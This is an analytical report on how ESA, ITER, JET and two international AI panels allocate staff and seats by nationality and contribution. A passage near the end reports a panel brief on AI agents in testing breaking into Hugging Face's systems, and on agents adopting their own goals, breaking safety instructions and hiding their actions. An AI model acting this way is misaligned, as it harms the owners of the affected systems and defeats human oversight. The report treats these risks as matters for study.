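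ESA's shortlisting priority for underrepresented states, which also appears in ESA's *Assistant Administrator*, is weaker than it sounds because internal candidates come first. They are drawn from the existing staff, where those states by definition have too few people. The April 2026 notice repeats the Convention's clause on an adequate distribution of posts but leaves out the priority. ESA may have dropped the policy, or it may have only removed the sentence from the notice.

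Governments have more direct influence over the top posts. The Council appoints ESA's senior managers by a two-thirds majority of all members, on the Director General's recommendation. The Director General appoints everyone else.

It is hard to tell how well the staff clause works, because ESA doesn't seem to publish anything like CERN's tables of staff by nationality. In its diversity plan, ESA (2022) called geographical diversity a "foundational priority" but gave no figures for it, although it gave the share of women on the staff (29%) and set a target of 40% women among new recruits. A government can probably get the nationality figures through its delegation, but outsiders can't work out whether Germany, for example, has as few staff relative to its contribution at ESA as it has at CERN.

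The staff are also less than half of the people who work at ESA. The workforce is more than 7,700, according to the 2026 notice, and most of the 4,700 who aren't staff are probably employees of contractors. The staff clause doesn't apply to contractors' employees. If an Italian company supplies a Greek software engineer to ESA's control centre in Germany, the contract counts towards Italy's return, but the engineer's nationality isn't counted.

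### Trainees and astronauts

Germany, Portugal, Spain and some other governments have funded traineeships at ESA for their own nationals, much as governments pay for junior professional officers at the IAEA. The traineeships cost ESA little and take no posts away from other countries. But they give young people experience that helps them compete for staff jobs later, and this benefits only countries that can fund the traineeships. CEPS goes further and proposes that national space agencies lend ESA many more of their own experts. That would bring in skilled people quickly, but it would also bring the problem of divided loyalty that the UN had with officers lent by governments.

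Governments notice the nationality of astronauts more than that of other employees. In November 2022 ESA chose five new career astronauts from more than 22,500 applicants, one each from Belgium, France, Spain, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Germany, one of the largest contributors, had none, so ESA did not allocate places by size of contribution. It may have avoided choosing two people from one country, but five people are too few to tell.

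ESA also named a reserve of astronauts without permanent jobs, which gave governments a second way to influence who flies. Two members of the reserve, Marcus Wandt of Sweden and Sławosz Uznański of Poland, flew to the International Space Station on commercial missions. ESA had selected both men on merit, but they flew before most of their colleagues because their governments paid for the missions.

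### Lead scientists

Better figures exist for the scientists who lead the teams that build instruments for ESA's missions. Zarnecki and Parmar (2024), in *ESA Science Programme Missions*, counted 279 leaders and co-leaders in member states, on 28 missions that ESA selected between 1969 and 2020. They compared each country's share of these scientists with its share of the science budget. The scientists work for universities and institutes, not for ESA, and the study counts them by the location of their institute, not by their nationality.

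| Country | Share of science budget | Share of leaders ÷ share of budget | Same ratio, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 21.2% | 1.05 | 1.11 |
| United Kingdom | 15.4% | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| France | 14.9% | 1.27 | 1.42 |
| Italy | 11.6% | 1.20 | 1.24 |
| Spain | 7.2% | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Netherlands | 4.4% | 0.65 | 1.85 |
| Sweden | 2.6% | 2.08 | 1.65 |

The last column gives more weight to large missions and to missions with few leaders, and counts a co-leader as half a leader. This moves the Netherlands from well below its share to well above it, so whether the Dutch do badly depends on the weights.

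ESA selects instruments mainly by competition, although Zarnecki and Parmar note that international balance can also matter a good deal. The four largest contributors still came fairly close to their budget shares, probably because they have many space scientists and can afford to build instruments. Spain, Poland (0.41) and Portugal (0.31) did not, though Poland and Portugal joined ESA late. Large contributors can apparently do well without a guarantee, but the spread between countries is much wider than a floor of 0.8 or 0.98 would allow.

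### The hiring round that began in 2026

ESA planned to add 520 staff in an expansion starting in 2026, including data scientists, IT specialists, project officers and business analysts, according to SpaceNews' *ESA to hire 520 new staff as workforce expansion begins in 2026*. This would increase its staff by about 17%, which gives ESA a much better chance to change its balance of nationalities than CERN has with its low turnover.

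Even so, the effect on any one country would be modest. Suppose a country pays 20% of the budget but has 12% of the 3,000 staff, which gives it a staff coefficient of 0.6. If its nationals got 20% of the new posts, the coefficient would rise to about 0.66. They would have to take about two thirds of the new posts for it to reach 1.

The 2025 pledges changed the share of contracts and staff each country could expect. Spain doubled its contribution while the total rose by 31%, so its share went up by about half. If Spain's share of the staff stayed the same, its staff coefficient would fall by about a third. Contracts can keep up with a change like this because new money pays for new contracts, but staffing can't because most posts are already occupied.

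### Applying contract rules to jobs

A guaranteed return affects how governments judge their membership. The UK Space Agency describes Britain's contract coefficient as a primary indicator of the direct financial return on its spending at ESA. In 2022 British companies were getting back only 93p for each pound, after overheads, so the agency paid for programmes to help them bid. By the end of 2024 the figure had risen to 99p, according to Payload's *UK Reports Record ESA Contract Wins in 2024*. British companies won £844 million of contracts in that period, so the difference is worth about £50 million. Some of the improvement may be due to ESA's duty to correct shortfalls.

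It isn't clear whether governments that expect a fixed share of contracts also demand a fixed share of jobs. They might press less for jobs because the contracts already give them something to show their taxpayers. That would explain why ESA's members have kept a vague staff clause alongside a very precise contract rule for 50 years. But governments may simply press hardest on whatever figure they are given. CERN calculates a coefficient for staff, and some of its members have tied their support for its next collider to improving that coefficient. Both explanations fit the two organizations, and the second suggests that ESA would face more pressure over jobs if it published a staff coefficient.

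A floor like the one for contracts would work badly for staff. A country that pays 1% of ESA's budget would be due 30 of 3,000 posts. If one of the 30 resigned, the country's coefficient would drop to 0.97, below a floor of 0.98, and ESA would have to look for a replacement of the same nationality, so in practice the floor would become a nationality quota. With a floor of 0.8, the country could lose six people before it had a claim. This is less of a problem for contracts, because a company can move a small part of its work to another country, while ESA can't divide an engineer's job.

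Fair contribution would be no easier to apply to staff. ESA would hire the best people first and then ask their governments to pay more, so a government that didn't want to pay could try to stop ESA from hiring its nationals. Each employee's post would also depend on money from their own government, which is what the UN was trying to end when it sent back the officers governments had lent it.

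## ITER and JET: fusion projects staffed partly by their members

Some international projects let governments supply staff as part of their required contributions. ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France, is one of them. Its seven members are the European Union (through Euratom, its nuclear energy community), China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States. They make most of the reactor's parts at home and ship them to France, and they can also lend ITER staff from their institutes and companies. JET, an earlier European fusion project in Britain, relied on lent staff too. Colleagues there did the same work for different pay, which led to lawsuits that lasted from 1983 to 2007.

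### What each member pays

Euratom pays 5/11 of ITER's construction costs (45.5%) and each of the other six members pays 1/11 (9.1%), according to the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2006)240* (2006). Euratom pays the most because Europe hosts the reactor. The memorandum also lists the shares as 50% for Euratom and 10% for each of the others. These add up to 110% because they include a 10% reserve, which the members would have to release unanimously. Once the reactor is running, Euratom's share will fall to 34%, while Japan and the United States will each pay 13% and the other four members 10% each.

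ITER's members provide more than 80% of the resources for construction in kind. Negotiators divided the reactor into about 90 component packages and allocated them among the members. Each member has a Domestic Agency, an office that delivers its share. Most of the jobs a member's contribution pays for are therefore in its own factories. India, for example, made the cryostat, the vacuum vessel that encloses the reactor. This weakens the argument that a member also needs a matching share of the jobs in France, but the ITER Agreement, the project's founding treaty, still supports that argument.

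### What the treaty says about staff

The ITER Agreement, reproduced in the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 17 November 2006 on Provisional Application of the Agreement* (2006), requires ITER to appoint staff on the basis of their qualifications and also to take into account "an adequate distribution of posts among the Members in relation to their contributions". The ESA Convention has almost the same clause but omits "in relation to their contributions". An ITER member can therefore cite the treaty when comparing its posts with its contributions, but the treaty sets no minimum and provides no remedy for a shortfall.

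The Agreement also lets members second staff to ITER and counts them as a contribution in kind. All staff, seconded or not, must refuse instructions from governments, and the members promise not to try to influence them.

Members have also had a formal role in hiring. Under ITER's early staff regulations (ITER Organization, 2012), candidates had to be nationals of a member and have a Domestic Agency's nomination. A board drawn mainly from ITER's staff then examined the nominees and advised the Director-General. Contracts ran for up to five years, and a member could ask the Director-General for a consultation before the contract of one of its nationals was renewed. ITER has revised these regulations many times since, but still uses the term "nominated" applications in its latest recruitment figures.

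ITER applicants must apply under the nationality of a member. According to the ITER Organization's *Recruitment FAQs*, people with two eligible nationalities can choose which to use, but they can't switch after ITER hires them unless they give up the first one. Hiring a French-American engineer can therefore reduce the shortage of American staff or add to the surplus of Europeans, depending on which nationality the engineer chose.

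In 2003 ITER's members were deadlocked over whether to build the reactor in Europe or Japan. To host it, Europe agreed to back a Japanese candidate for Director-General, pass some of its component work to Japanese suppliers, and accept more Japanese staff than Japan's contribution would justify. Europe could not ensure that Japanese candidates would apply, however, and by the end of 2015 ITER had 25 Japanese staff out of 642, less than half of what the contribution alone would have justified.

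### Staff and cost shares in 2015 and 2025

ITER had 1,092 staff at the end of 2025, according to the ITER Organization's *2025 Report on Human Resources*. The figures for 2015 come from percentages in the ITER Organization's *2016 Social Report*. The return coefficients are based on shares of construction costs:

| Member | Share of costs | Staff in 2015 | Staff in 2025 | Staff at exact balance in 2025 | Coefficient in 2025 |
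|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 45.5% | 446 | 684 | 496 | 1.38 |
| Russia | 9.1% | 30 | 103 | 99 | 1.04 |
| China | 9.1% | 55 | 100 | 99 | 1.01 |
| South Korea | 9.1% | 32 | 73 | 99 | 0.74 |
| Japan | 9.1% | 25 | 58 | 99 | 0.58 |
| United States | 9.1% | 32 | 42 | 99 | 0.42 |
| India | 9.1% | 22 | 19 | 99 | 0.19 |

The 2025 total also includes 13 people from Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom, whom ITER counts separately.

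Six ITER members pay the same share, so the differences in their staffing can't be due to what they pay. Russia more than tripled its staff in ten years and reached the share its payments would justify. The United States added only ten people while the whole staff grew by 70%, and India lost three. Europe's share of the staff fell from 69% to 63%, but it still had 188 more people than its payments would justify.

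Location probably explains much of the European surplus, as it does the French surplus at CERN. ITER's figures don't show how much, or whether the French crowd out other Europeans, because they count Europe as a single member.

The coefficients also depend on which payments are used to calculate them. Nuclear Engineering International reported that Euratom provided about €136 million of the €387 million that members contributed in 2015. That is 35%, well below its agreed share of the whole project. Based on that year's payments, Europe's coefficient would have been 2.0 instead of 1.5. The agreed shares are a better basis because members pay unevenly from year to year, but these shares will change too. With the shares planned for the operating phase, the same 2025 staff would give Europe a coefficient of 1.84 and the United States 0.30.

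### Why India has so few staff

India was already clearly short of staff at ITER in August 2020, when it had 28 of the 961 staff. A 9% share would have been about 87. When Kamble asked about this for *Not On The Money* (2020), ITER's head of communications, Laban Coblentz, replied that ITER recruits on merit and doesn't try to meet quotas. ITER therefore doesn't keep posts empty for a member that is short of staff.

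A member can pay much more towards ITER's staff than its own nationals there cost. ITER spent €191 million on staff in 2025, or about €175,000 per person. If India paid its usual eleventh of that, its share would be about €17 million, while its 19 nationals cost about €3 million.

Many Indians apply to ITER. They made 244 of the 1,850 applications in 2024, according to the ITER Organization's *2024 Report on Human Resources*, and 396 of the 3,386 in 2025. ITER hired 103 external applicants in those two years, and none was Indian. At the average success rate, Indians would have won about 13 of the jobs, so chance almost certainly doesn't explain the result. The published figures don't show whether the applicants lacked the right experience or whether something in the selection process worked against them. CERN, too, has selected almost none of its many Indian applicants.

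India's own rules may be part of the problem. Kamble describes India's ITER staff as nuclear scientists and engineers with at least ten years in the government's Department of Atomic Energy. If India still relies on that group, it has few strong candidates, even if many other people apply. The government also limits how long its staff can stay in France. An Indian staff member told Kamble of only one exception, a two-year extension in 2014.

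The limit makes sense if the aim is to bring knowledge home, since India wants to build its own fusion reactor. But India has to keep winning new posts just to maintain its numbers. Turnover among Indian staff in 2025 was 31.6%, or six people, compared with 5.5% for the staff as a whole. At six departures a year and with no new recruits, there would be no Indian staff left in about three years.

Coblentz said China had "worked very hard" to reach a 9% share of staff, and that ITER depends heavily on members' help with recruitment. Effort may not be enough everywhere, though. The United States has less than half of its share, even though it offers a scheme to even out the taxes of its citizens at ITER, who usually still have to file American tax returns.

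India also has less reason to compete for staff posts because it can send people to ITER in another way.

### Project associates

Most people that members lend to ITER are "project associates". *ITER Project Associates* (Frentz, 2023) sets out the rules. An associate remains employed by a "home institute", which can be a laboratory, a university, a Domestic Agency or a company that already works on the project. ITER publishes a description of the work, institutes from any member propose candidates, and ITER decides whether they are suitable. An assignment normally lasts up to four years and can be extended by two.

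The home institute keeps paying the associate's salary and social contributions, but ITER may refund that money. ITER can also pay the associate an allowance of up to €5,000 a month. When ITER refunds the institute, the associate may cost it nothing, so the arrangement is closer to hiring from an agency than to the UN's use of gratis personnel, whom governments lent at their own expense.

Associates aren't ITER staff and don't have the legal immunities that staff have. ITER reserves the term "seconded staff" for a much smaller group who belong to its staff but are paid by an employer at home. The founders expected this group to be large. Their draft regulations said only about half of the staff should be ITER's own employees, but the members dropped that proportion in 2008. ITER had 12 seconded staff at the end of 2016 and five at the end of 2025. Its recruitment page now says secondment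 "remains exceptional".

Associates have largely replaced seconded staff. ITER redesigned the associate scheme in 2016 to bring in up to 200 experts. It had 244 associates in 2021, according to the ITER Organization's *2021 Report on Human Resources*, and 219 at the end of 2025. Members may have preferred sending associates to seconding staff because they could get a refund. Associates may also suit ITER because they don't count towards the cap its members set on staff numbers, which was 1,170 in 2024.

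Of the 219 associates in 2025, 152 came from India, 25 from Europe, 16 from Russia, 15 from China, six from South Korea, five from Japan and none from the United States. About four fifths worked in the construction department. In a typical call from 2026, *IPA for Control System Development for Blanket Assembly Transporter*, the ITER Organization sought someone to develop the controls for a machine that helps install the reactor's inner lining.

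Counting associates as well as staff raises India's coefficient from 0.19 to 1.43, because 171 of the 1,311 people in the combined total were Indian. The American coefficient falls from 0.42 to 0.35. Coblentz made the same point about India in 2020, when it had 116 associates, and noted that India had more people at ITER than any other non-European member.

Kamble objects to treating associates and staff as equal, because their jobs are very different. Associates mostly support the staff and have little authority to make decisions. They also don't have to take their knowledge back to India's government, whereas the Indian staff sign a commitment to return to government service. For a country that joined to learn how to build a reactor, 152 associates may be worth less than the 80 missing staff would have been.

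### Recruiting outside Europe

ITER has tried to attract more people from underrepresented members since Pietro Barabaschi became Director-General in late 2022. It simplified its job requirements, widened the range of grades so that younger people could apply, and improved benefits for expatriates and parents. Between 2022 and 2025, the share of people from outside the EU rose from 30% to 37% among applicants and from 42% to 69% among newcomers.

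The rise in applications can explain only a small part of the change in hiring. In 2022, applicants from outside the EU were already about 1.7 times as likely to get a job as those from inside it. If that advantage had stayed the same, the increase in applications would have raised their share of newcomers to about 49%. But by 2025 they were nearly four times as likely to be hired, with ITER taking on 40 of its 1,239 applicants from outside the EU and 18 of its 2,147 from inside it.

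Managers may now give nationality much more weight than Coblentz's remark about quotas suggests. Better benefits may also have attracted stronger candidates from far away, and some Domestic Agencies may choose their nominees carefully. Figures on how many applicants from each member reach the interview stage would help to separate these explanations, but ITER doesn't publish them.

The category "non-EU" also obscures which members benefited. China and Russia, which ended 2025 with slightly more than their exact share, supplied 17 of the 40 newcomers. Japan supplied 12, South Korea six, the United States five and India none. ITER could meet any target for non-EU staff by hiring more Russians, without reducing the American and Indian shortages. The share of staff from outside the EU rose from 30.8% to 36.2% in three years, much faster than the change at CERN, although ITER has less than half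 as many staff.

### The job cuts of July 2026

ITER then had to cut jobs because several members were expected to pay less cash than planned. In June 2026 its Council, where the members sit, told the Director-General to reduce the staff. ITER expected a shortfall of about €170 million a year, a fifth of its income, and the loss of 6% to 8% of its posts, or 66 to 87 people based on 2025 figures. It offered voluntary departures first and sent out the first dismissal letters on 22 July.

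ITER's official reason for cutting a post was that it had postponed the work attached to it. Three unions that represent European Commission staff questioned this in Renouveau & Démocratie's *Staff reductions decided at the ITER Organization (IO) in July 2026* (2026). They cited reports that ITER had also considered how much each person earned, and they complained about short notice and secrecy. Their long list of objections doesn't mention nationality. The unions weren't neutral, but they would have had good reason to object if ITER had protected or singled out particular nationalities.

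Because the treaty relates posts to contributions, a member that had paid in full could have argued for the harsher approach of dismissing the nationals of members in arrears first. The unions wanted action against those members, but not against their citizens. Dismissing people because their government was late with its payments would have punished them for something they couldn't control. It would also have made their jobs depend on their government's goodwill, which would be hard to reconcile with their duty to ignore its instructions.

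Nationality matters more when a member leaves ITER, because employees from that country can lose their jobs. The 2012 staff regulations provided compensation in such cases. Some British staff, however, have stayed on with the Council's approval since Britain left Euratom.

Job cuts can stop a staff from becoming more balanced by nationality, even when they ignore nationality. ITER had improved its balance through recruitment, with 58 newcomers in 2025, but it told the people it dismissed in 2026 that it had no suitable vacancies for them. India is the most exposed to cuts because it has so few staff at ITER that losing two would reduce its share of the workforce by a tenth.

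### Two employers at JET

The Joint European Torus (JET) was a fusion experiment at Culham, near Oxford. Euratom and national research bodies ran it as a joint undertaking from 1978 to 1999, with the UK Atomic Energy Authority (UKAEA) as host. The scientists and engineers the UKAEA supplied remained its employees, on its pay. Those from the other members' laboratories worked alongside them but held temporary posts with the European Communities, the forerunner of the EU, at considerably higher pay.

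A person's pay depended on which organization had supplied them, not on their nationality. But the UKAEA's staff were mostly British, so the effect was close to that of a nationality rule. This reversed the usual pattern, in which the host country's nationals do best.

In 1983, a group of UKAEA employees went to the European Court of Justice after the European Commission refused their request for Community posts. According to the judgment, archived on lagen.nu, they argued that the refusal broke JET's statutes, that the statutes were themselves unlawful, and that the Commission hadn't explained its decision properly. In *Ainsworth v Commission and Council*, decided in January 1987, the court held that it alone, not the British courts, could hear such claims. It accepted that unequal treatment needed an objective justification, but found one in the UKAEA's special position as JET's host and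 ruled against the employees.

The next challenge, *Henk Altmann and Margaret Casson v Commission of the European Communities* (1996), succeeded. The Court of First Instance, the EU's lower court, annulled the Commission's refusals to give the claimants Community posts. JET had by then lasted much longer than its founders had planned, and the court no longer accepted the justification that had satisfied the judges in 1987. In another 1996 case, archived by BAILII, the court held that limits on the mobility of UKAEA staff could not be stricter than those on other JET researchers without an objective reason.

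The last and most expensive cases came from contractors, who were less directly connected to the Commission than the UKAEA's employees had been. They sought damages because the Commission had never recruited them as temporary staff. Ninety-five sued in *Sanders And Others v Commission (Staff Regulations)*. Another 13, led by Richard Eagle, brought a parallel case, which the Court of First Instance (2004) decided on the same day in October 2004. The Commission had to compensate them, but the court limited how far back they could claim. Although the staff rules set no deadline, the court held that people must act within a reasonable time of learning the relevant facts.

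The two sides then had to settle how much the workers had lost. The court itself set the compensation in the Sanders case, as recorded in a notice in the Official Journal of the European Union (2007). The total for both cases was almost £30 million, according to The Lawyer's *Monckton forces Euro Commission into £30m payout to UK workers*.

That is roughly £275,000 for each of the 108 claimants. It compensated them for not having Community posts, so it gives some idea of the gap between the two kinds of employment. If it covered five years, the loss would be about £55,000 a year. The sum may include interest and lost benefits, so the gap in salary was probably smaller.

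The joint undertaking had ended long before the Commission paid. From 2000 the UKAEA operated JET under contract, and scientists from other European laboratories came to run experiments. The visitors still had different employers, but they were no longer part of a single permanent team with JET's operators.

### Pay, loyalty and line management

Lending staff makes unequal pay almost unavoidable because each lender has its own salary scale. ITER's allowance only reduces the gap. ITER's own staff took home an average of about €8,900 a month in 2025, including allowances. An associate on the maximum allowance would need a home salary of about €3,900 a month to match that. Many European engineers earn that much, but many Indian engineers probably don't. The comparison is rough because staff tend to have more senior jobs than associates. But some staff and associates must do similar work, and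 they can easily find out what each other earns.

A repeat of the JET lawsuits is less likely at ITER. The JET claimants relied on EU law's principle of equal treatment. ITER's staff take their disputes to the administrative tribunal of the International Labour Organization under the staff regulations, which don't cover associates. ITER also limits how long associates can stay. Someone who has already worked at the site under a different status must normally stay away for at least a third of the time they worked there before returning as an associate. These limits make it harder for people to spend decades beside better-paid colleagues, as some did at JET, but ITER also regularly loses people who know the machine as a result.

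The effect on loyalty is less predictable. Associates promise to take no instructions from any government or other outside authority, and the promise binds them even after they leave. But like other lent staff, they depend on an employer at home. If that employer is a company, it may want to sell ITER something related to the associate's work. ITER checks for such conflicts at the start, and extends a stay beyond four years only if the company keeps out of related contracts in the meantime.

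Employing people directly doesn't guarantee their independence from their governments either. ITER's direct employees from India come from a government department and have agreed to return to it, while the Indian associates ITER borrows have made no such commitment, according to Kamble's source. The Indian government may therefore have more influence over the direct employees than over the associates.

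Managers have less control over an associate than over a member of staff. An ITER officer assigns and checks the work, but the home institute approves leave, keeps the person's training up to date and is responsible for their health and safety. The institute also decides on pay rises and promotion, and it hears how well the associate has performed only if the two sides agreed on this beforehand. The 2012 rules for seconded staff dealt with this better by requiring the home employer to use ITER's appraisals when it set the person's pay.

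ITER fills posts in executive management, security and safety only with its own employees, not with staff on loan. This is its main safeguard against outside employers influencing its most important decisions. The rule also excludes most of India's personnel at ITER from these posts, since 152 are associates on loan and only 19 are staff.

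## International AI panels: seats shared out by nationality

Some international AI panels, whose members advise part time and keep their jobs elsewhere, also have geographic balance rules. On the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the rules apply to the 40 experts responsible for its reports. The International AI Safety Report, which began at a 2023 summit in Britain, has a spread of nationalities only among its reviewers, a separate panel nominated by governments to comment on drafts. The chair chooses the writers for their expertise.

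### The UN panel's membership rules

The UN General Assembly adopted the panel's founding resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*, without a vote in August 2025. It calls for 40 members who serve for three years "in their personal capacity", not as representatives of their governments. No more than two may have the same nationality or affiliation, and UN employees can't serve. One co-chair must come from a developed country and the other from a developing one. The panel is to publish a yearly report summarizing existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI outside the military field. The report may inform policy but not prescribe it.

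The limit of two members per country is a nationality quota, though looser than the International Court of Justice's limit of one judge. It does not depend on financial contributions. Under the UN's formula for its own staff, the United States would get about five of the 40 seats. But the panel is funded from existing UN resources and voluntary gifts, with no assessed contributions of its own, so a large contributor has little basis for claiming more seats.

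Under the resolution, the Secretary-General is to recommend members on the basis of outstanding expertise, an interdisciplinary perspective, and geographical and gender balance, with "due consideration" to people nominated by governments. The resolution doesn't rank competence above geography, as the UN Charter's clause on staff does.

### How the UN chose the 40 members

The Secretary-General held an open call from 25 September to 31 October 2025. Candidates filled in a form and sent a CV of up to three pages, according to the United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates*. The post is unpaid. The call listed "reliability, safety & alignment" among many relevant fields, such as robotics, agriculture and international law.

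More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, about 65 for each seat. The UN's digital office, its telecommunications agency and UNESCO reviewed the applications. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*, the UN assessed all candidates on their expertise and then chose 40, also considering the other criteria. The UN seems to have used expertise to set a minimum standard for candidates rather than to rank them. With so many applicants, it could probably set that minimum fairly high. But the FAQ doesn't specify how many people met it or how much nationality counted after that.

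The General Assembly appointed the whole list on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. The United States, which had requested the vote, and Paraguay voted against. The US representative called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The Inquirer reported that the US government also objected to the "nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the members, and said it would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence. More seats would not have resolved these objections, and the United States already had two, the maximum for any country.

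Ukraine supported the panel but abstained because of one member nominated by Russia, who it said helped to manage a leading state-owned bank. The panel's list of members describes Andrei Neznamov as a managing director at Sberbank. Serving in a personal capacity doesn't change who pays a panel member's salary. ITER has the same difficulty with the people its members lend it.

### Who sits on the panel

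The members come from 37 countries. This table sorts them into the UN's five regional groups, using the nationalities and biographies in the panel's *Panel Members*. "Western Europe and others" includes North America, Australia, Israel and Türkiye.

| Region | UN member states | Panel members | Countries | Work on the safety of advanced models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 54 | 8 | Burkina Faso, Cabo Verde, Egypt, Ethiopia, Nigeria, Senegal, South Africa, Uganda | 0 |
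| Asia-Pacific | 54 | 10 | China (2), India, Iran, Japan, Pakistan, Philippines, Singapore, South Korea, United Arab Emirates | 0 |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 3 | Latvia, Poland, Russia | 0 |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 33 | 4 | Brazil, Chile, Mexico, Saint Kitts and Nevis | 0 |
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 15 | Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada, Finland, France, Germany (2), Israel, Italy, Spain, Türkiye, United Kingdom, United States (2) | 3 |

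The quota would have allowed 20 countries to fill the panel with two members each, but only China, Germany and the United States have two. The Secretary-General spread the seats much more widely than the quota required, though not equally among all UN members. Equal shares would have given Western Europe and others six seats instead of 15, and Africa 11 instead of eight.

Only three biographies indicate work on the safety of advanced models. Yoshua Bengio of Canada is co-president of LawZero, an AI safety nonprofit. Maximilian Nickel of Germany leads research at Meta on alignment, or getting AI systems to behave as people intend. Qinghua Lu of Australia contributes to national and international safety efforts. The biographies are only a few lines long, so other members may also work on safety.

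The nationality quota may have kept out some American safety researchers, but it can't be the main reason the panel has so few safety researchers, because the Secretary-General gave the two American seats to a specialist in AI for scientific discovery and a linguist. The panel's broad remit is a better explanation, since the panel also needs people who understand health, children's rights and the economy.

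Nationality is also a poor guide to where members work. Four of the eight Africans have posts at universities in Canada, Luxembourg, Switzerland and the United States. Eight members have posts at American universities, although only two count as American. The UN can meet a geographic balance rule much more easily without losing expertise when it can appoint, for example, a Senegalese computer scientist at Princeton. But the panel may gain less local knowledge from such appointments. China's representative wanted the panel's work to reflect the experiences of countries at different stages of development, and a professor who has spent years in the United States may know little more about Senegal's schools or hospitals than other members do.

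### What the panel has produced

The panel first met on 3 March 2026 and elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, as co-chairs. Four months later it published its first report, the *Preliminary Report*, whose central warning is that safeguards can't keep up with AI's growing capabilities. The report covers seven areas, from the science of AI to education, human rights and child safety. Bengio said science could not guarantee that more capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

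In September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a brief on an incident that summer, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), attributes the incident first to neglect of basic cybersecurity. The panel is more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. It doesn't predict a severe loss of human control, but it doesn't find the uncertainty reassuring.

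A panel with few safety specialists therefore chose a safety problem for its first brief. The press release quotes Bengio and Lu, two of the three specialists, so a small group may have done much of the work. The panel was also free to choose the topic. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that, in consultations before the UN's Geneva meeting on AI governance in July, governments were the only group to rank help for countries with little AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. If governments had set the panel's agenda, it might have addressed loss of control later.

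The panel had a mixed reception. Tanner and colleagues organized a discussion after the Geneva meeting, and several participants were fairly positive. More than one saw the meeting as the first real chance for governments of the Global South to shape AI governance. Writers at Fudan University in Shanghai also thought the UN process was especially important for those countries. The United States voted against the panel but still sent an official to speak at the meeting.

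Critics have focused on the panel's independence and ideas, not its mix of nationalities. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, argue that the report leaves open how the panel secures and demonstrates its independence. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects that the report's definition of AI leaves out the people who design the systems. He attributes this to an attempt to be neutral and to the influence of Bengio's concern with existential risk. If he is right about Bengio, a co-chair can shape a report more than the panel's mix of nationalities does.

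Some of the criticism concerns ties to companies. Four members work mainly for large American technology firms, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Judging by the biographies, the firms are Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce, and the four members are Ethiopian, French, German and Italian. A nationality quota doesn't limit this kind of influence, and the limit on affiliations does little because it applies to each company separately. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, also alleged close ties between the panel and donors who had financed AI companies. The European Commission was stricter about company ties when it recruited the EU's own panel of 60 AI experts. It required 80% of them to come from the EU or four associated countries, but it also required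 all of them to be independent of any AI provider.

### The International AI Safety Report

The British government commissioned the International AI Safety Report from Bengio, who therefore leads both bodies. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the next in February 2026. Under the rules in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), the chair appoints the writers and makes the final decision on the report's scope and content, including its wording.

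Governments give their views through the Expert Advisory Panel. Each country that attended the 2023 summit may nominate one person, and so may the EU, the UN and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Rwanda has the same representation as China. The panel meets at least twice for each report and comments on drafts. The chair tries to reach consensus, but decides if that fails. Nominees who still disagree with the near-final version can't block or rewrite a passage, but they can have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix.

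Governments often choose officials as their nominees. The UK government's July 2025 membership list for the *International AI Safety Report* names 28 national nominees, at least 16 of whom worked for or advised ministries or government agencies. The American nominee was a lawyer at the Department of Commerce. A lawyer can help the writers understand how the US government will interpret a chapter, but probably shouldn't write the chapter on how AI models evade tests.

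The second edition had 33 writers apart from the chair. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists the writers' institutions but not their nationalities. At least 11 worked at American universities or research groups, and most of the rest worked in Europe or Canada. One worked at Concordia AI in Beijing, and none listed an institution in Africa or Latin America. Several came from groups that specialize in the risks of AI, such as Apollo Research and SaferAI. The reviewers were more varied. The senior advisers included professors from Brazil, Chile and China, and companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic also commented.

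By then the United States had withdrawn from the advisory panel and was no longer among the nominating countries. Researchers at American institutions still wrote a third of the report, as their places had never depended on their government.

### Balance among authors or among reviewers

Both designs keep governments away from the final text, unlike the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), where governments help define the questions and approve the summary for policymakers. Each round of IPCC reports takes six or seven years. Tony Oweke, who negotiated for developing countries over the UN panel, writes in a Council on Foreign Relations article that those countries wanted governments to have some part in guiding the panel and more influence over nominations, and that richer countries strongly opposed this. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific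 Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed something in between, with a separate council that could change the wording by a two-thirds majority and would approve the final report.

To compensate for the lack of government control, the UN balanced the report's authors by nationality. A Ugandan or Brazilian member can add a neglected problem to the report without having to ask someone else. The drawback is that each seat serves several purposes, and only a few go to specialists in any one subject. The resolution does not include a procedure for settling disagreements among members, and Britain urged them to agree on one and publish it.

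The Safety Report can have as many specialists as its chair wants, from any country. But countries with few writers have to trust the chair to take their nominees' comments seriously, so it matters a great deal who appoints the chair. Britain appointed the chair, and its AI Security Institute still provides much of the secretariat. The UK government (2025) has promised to provide a secretariat only until the report finds a long-term international home. A permanent body with such a powerful chair would probably face the kind of bargaining that ITER's members went through over their first Director-General.

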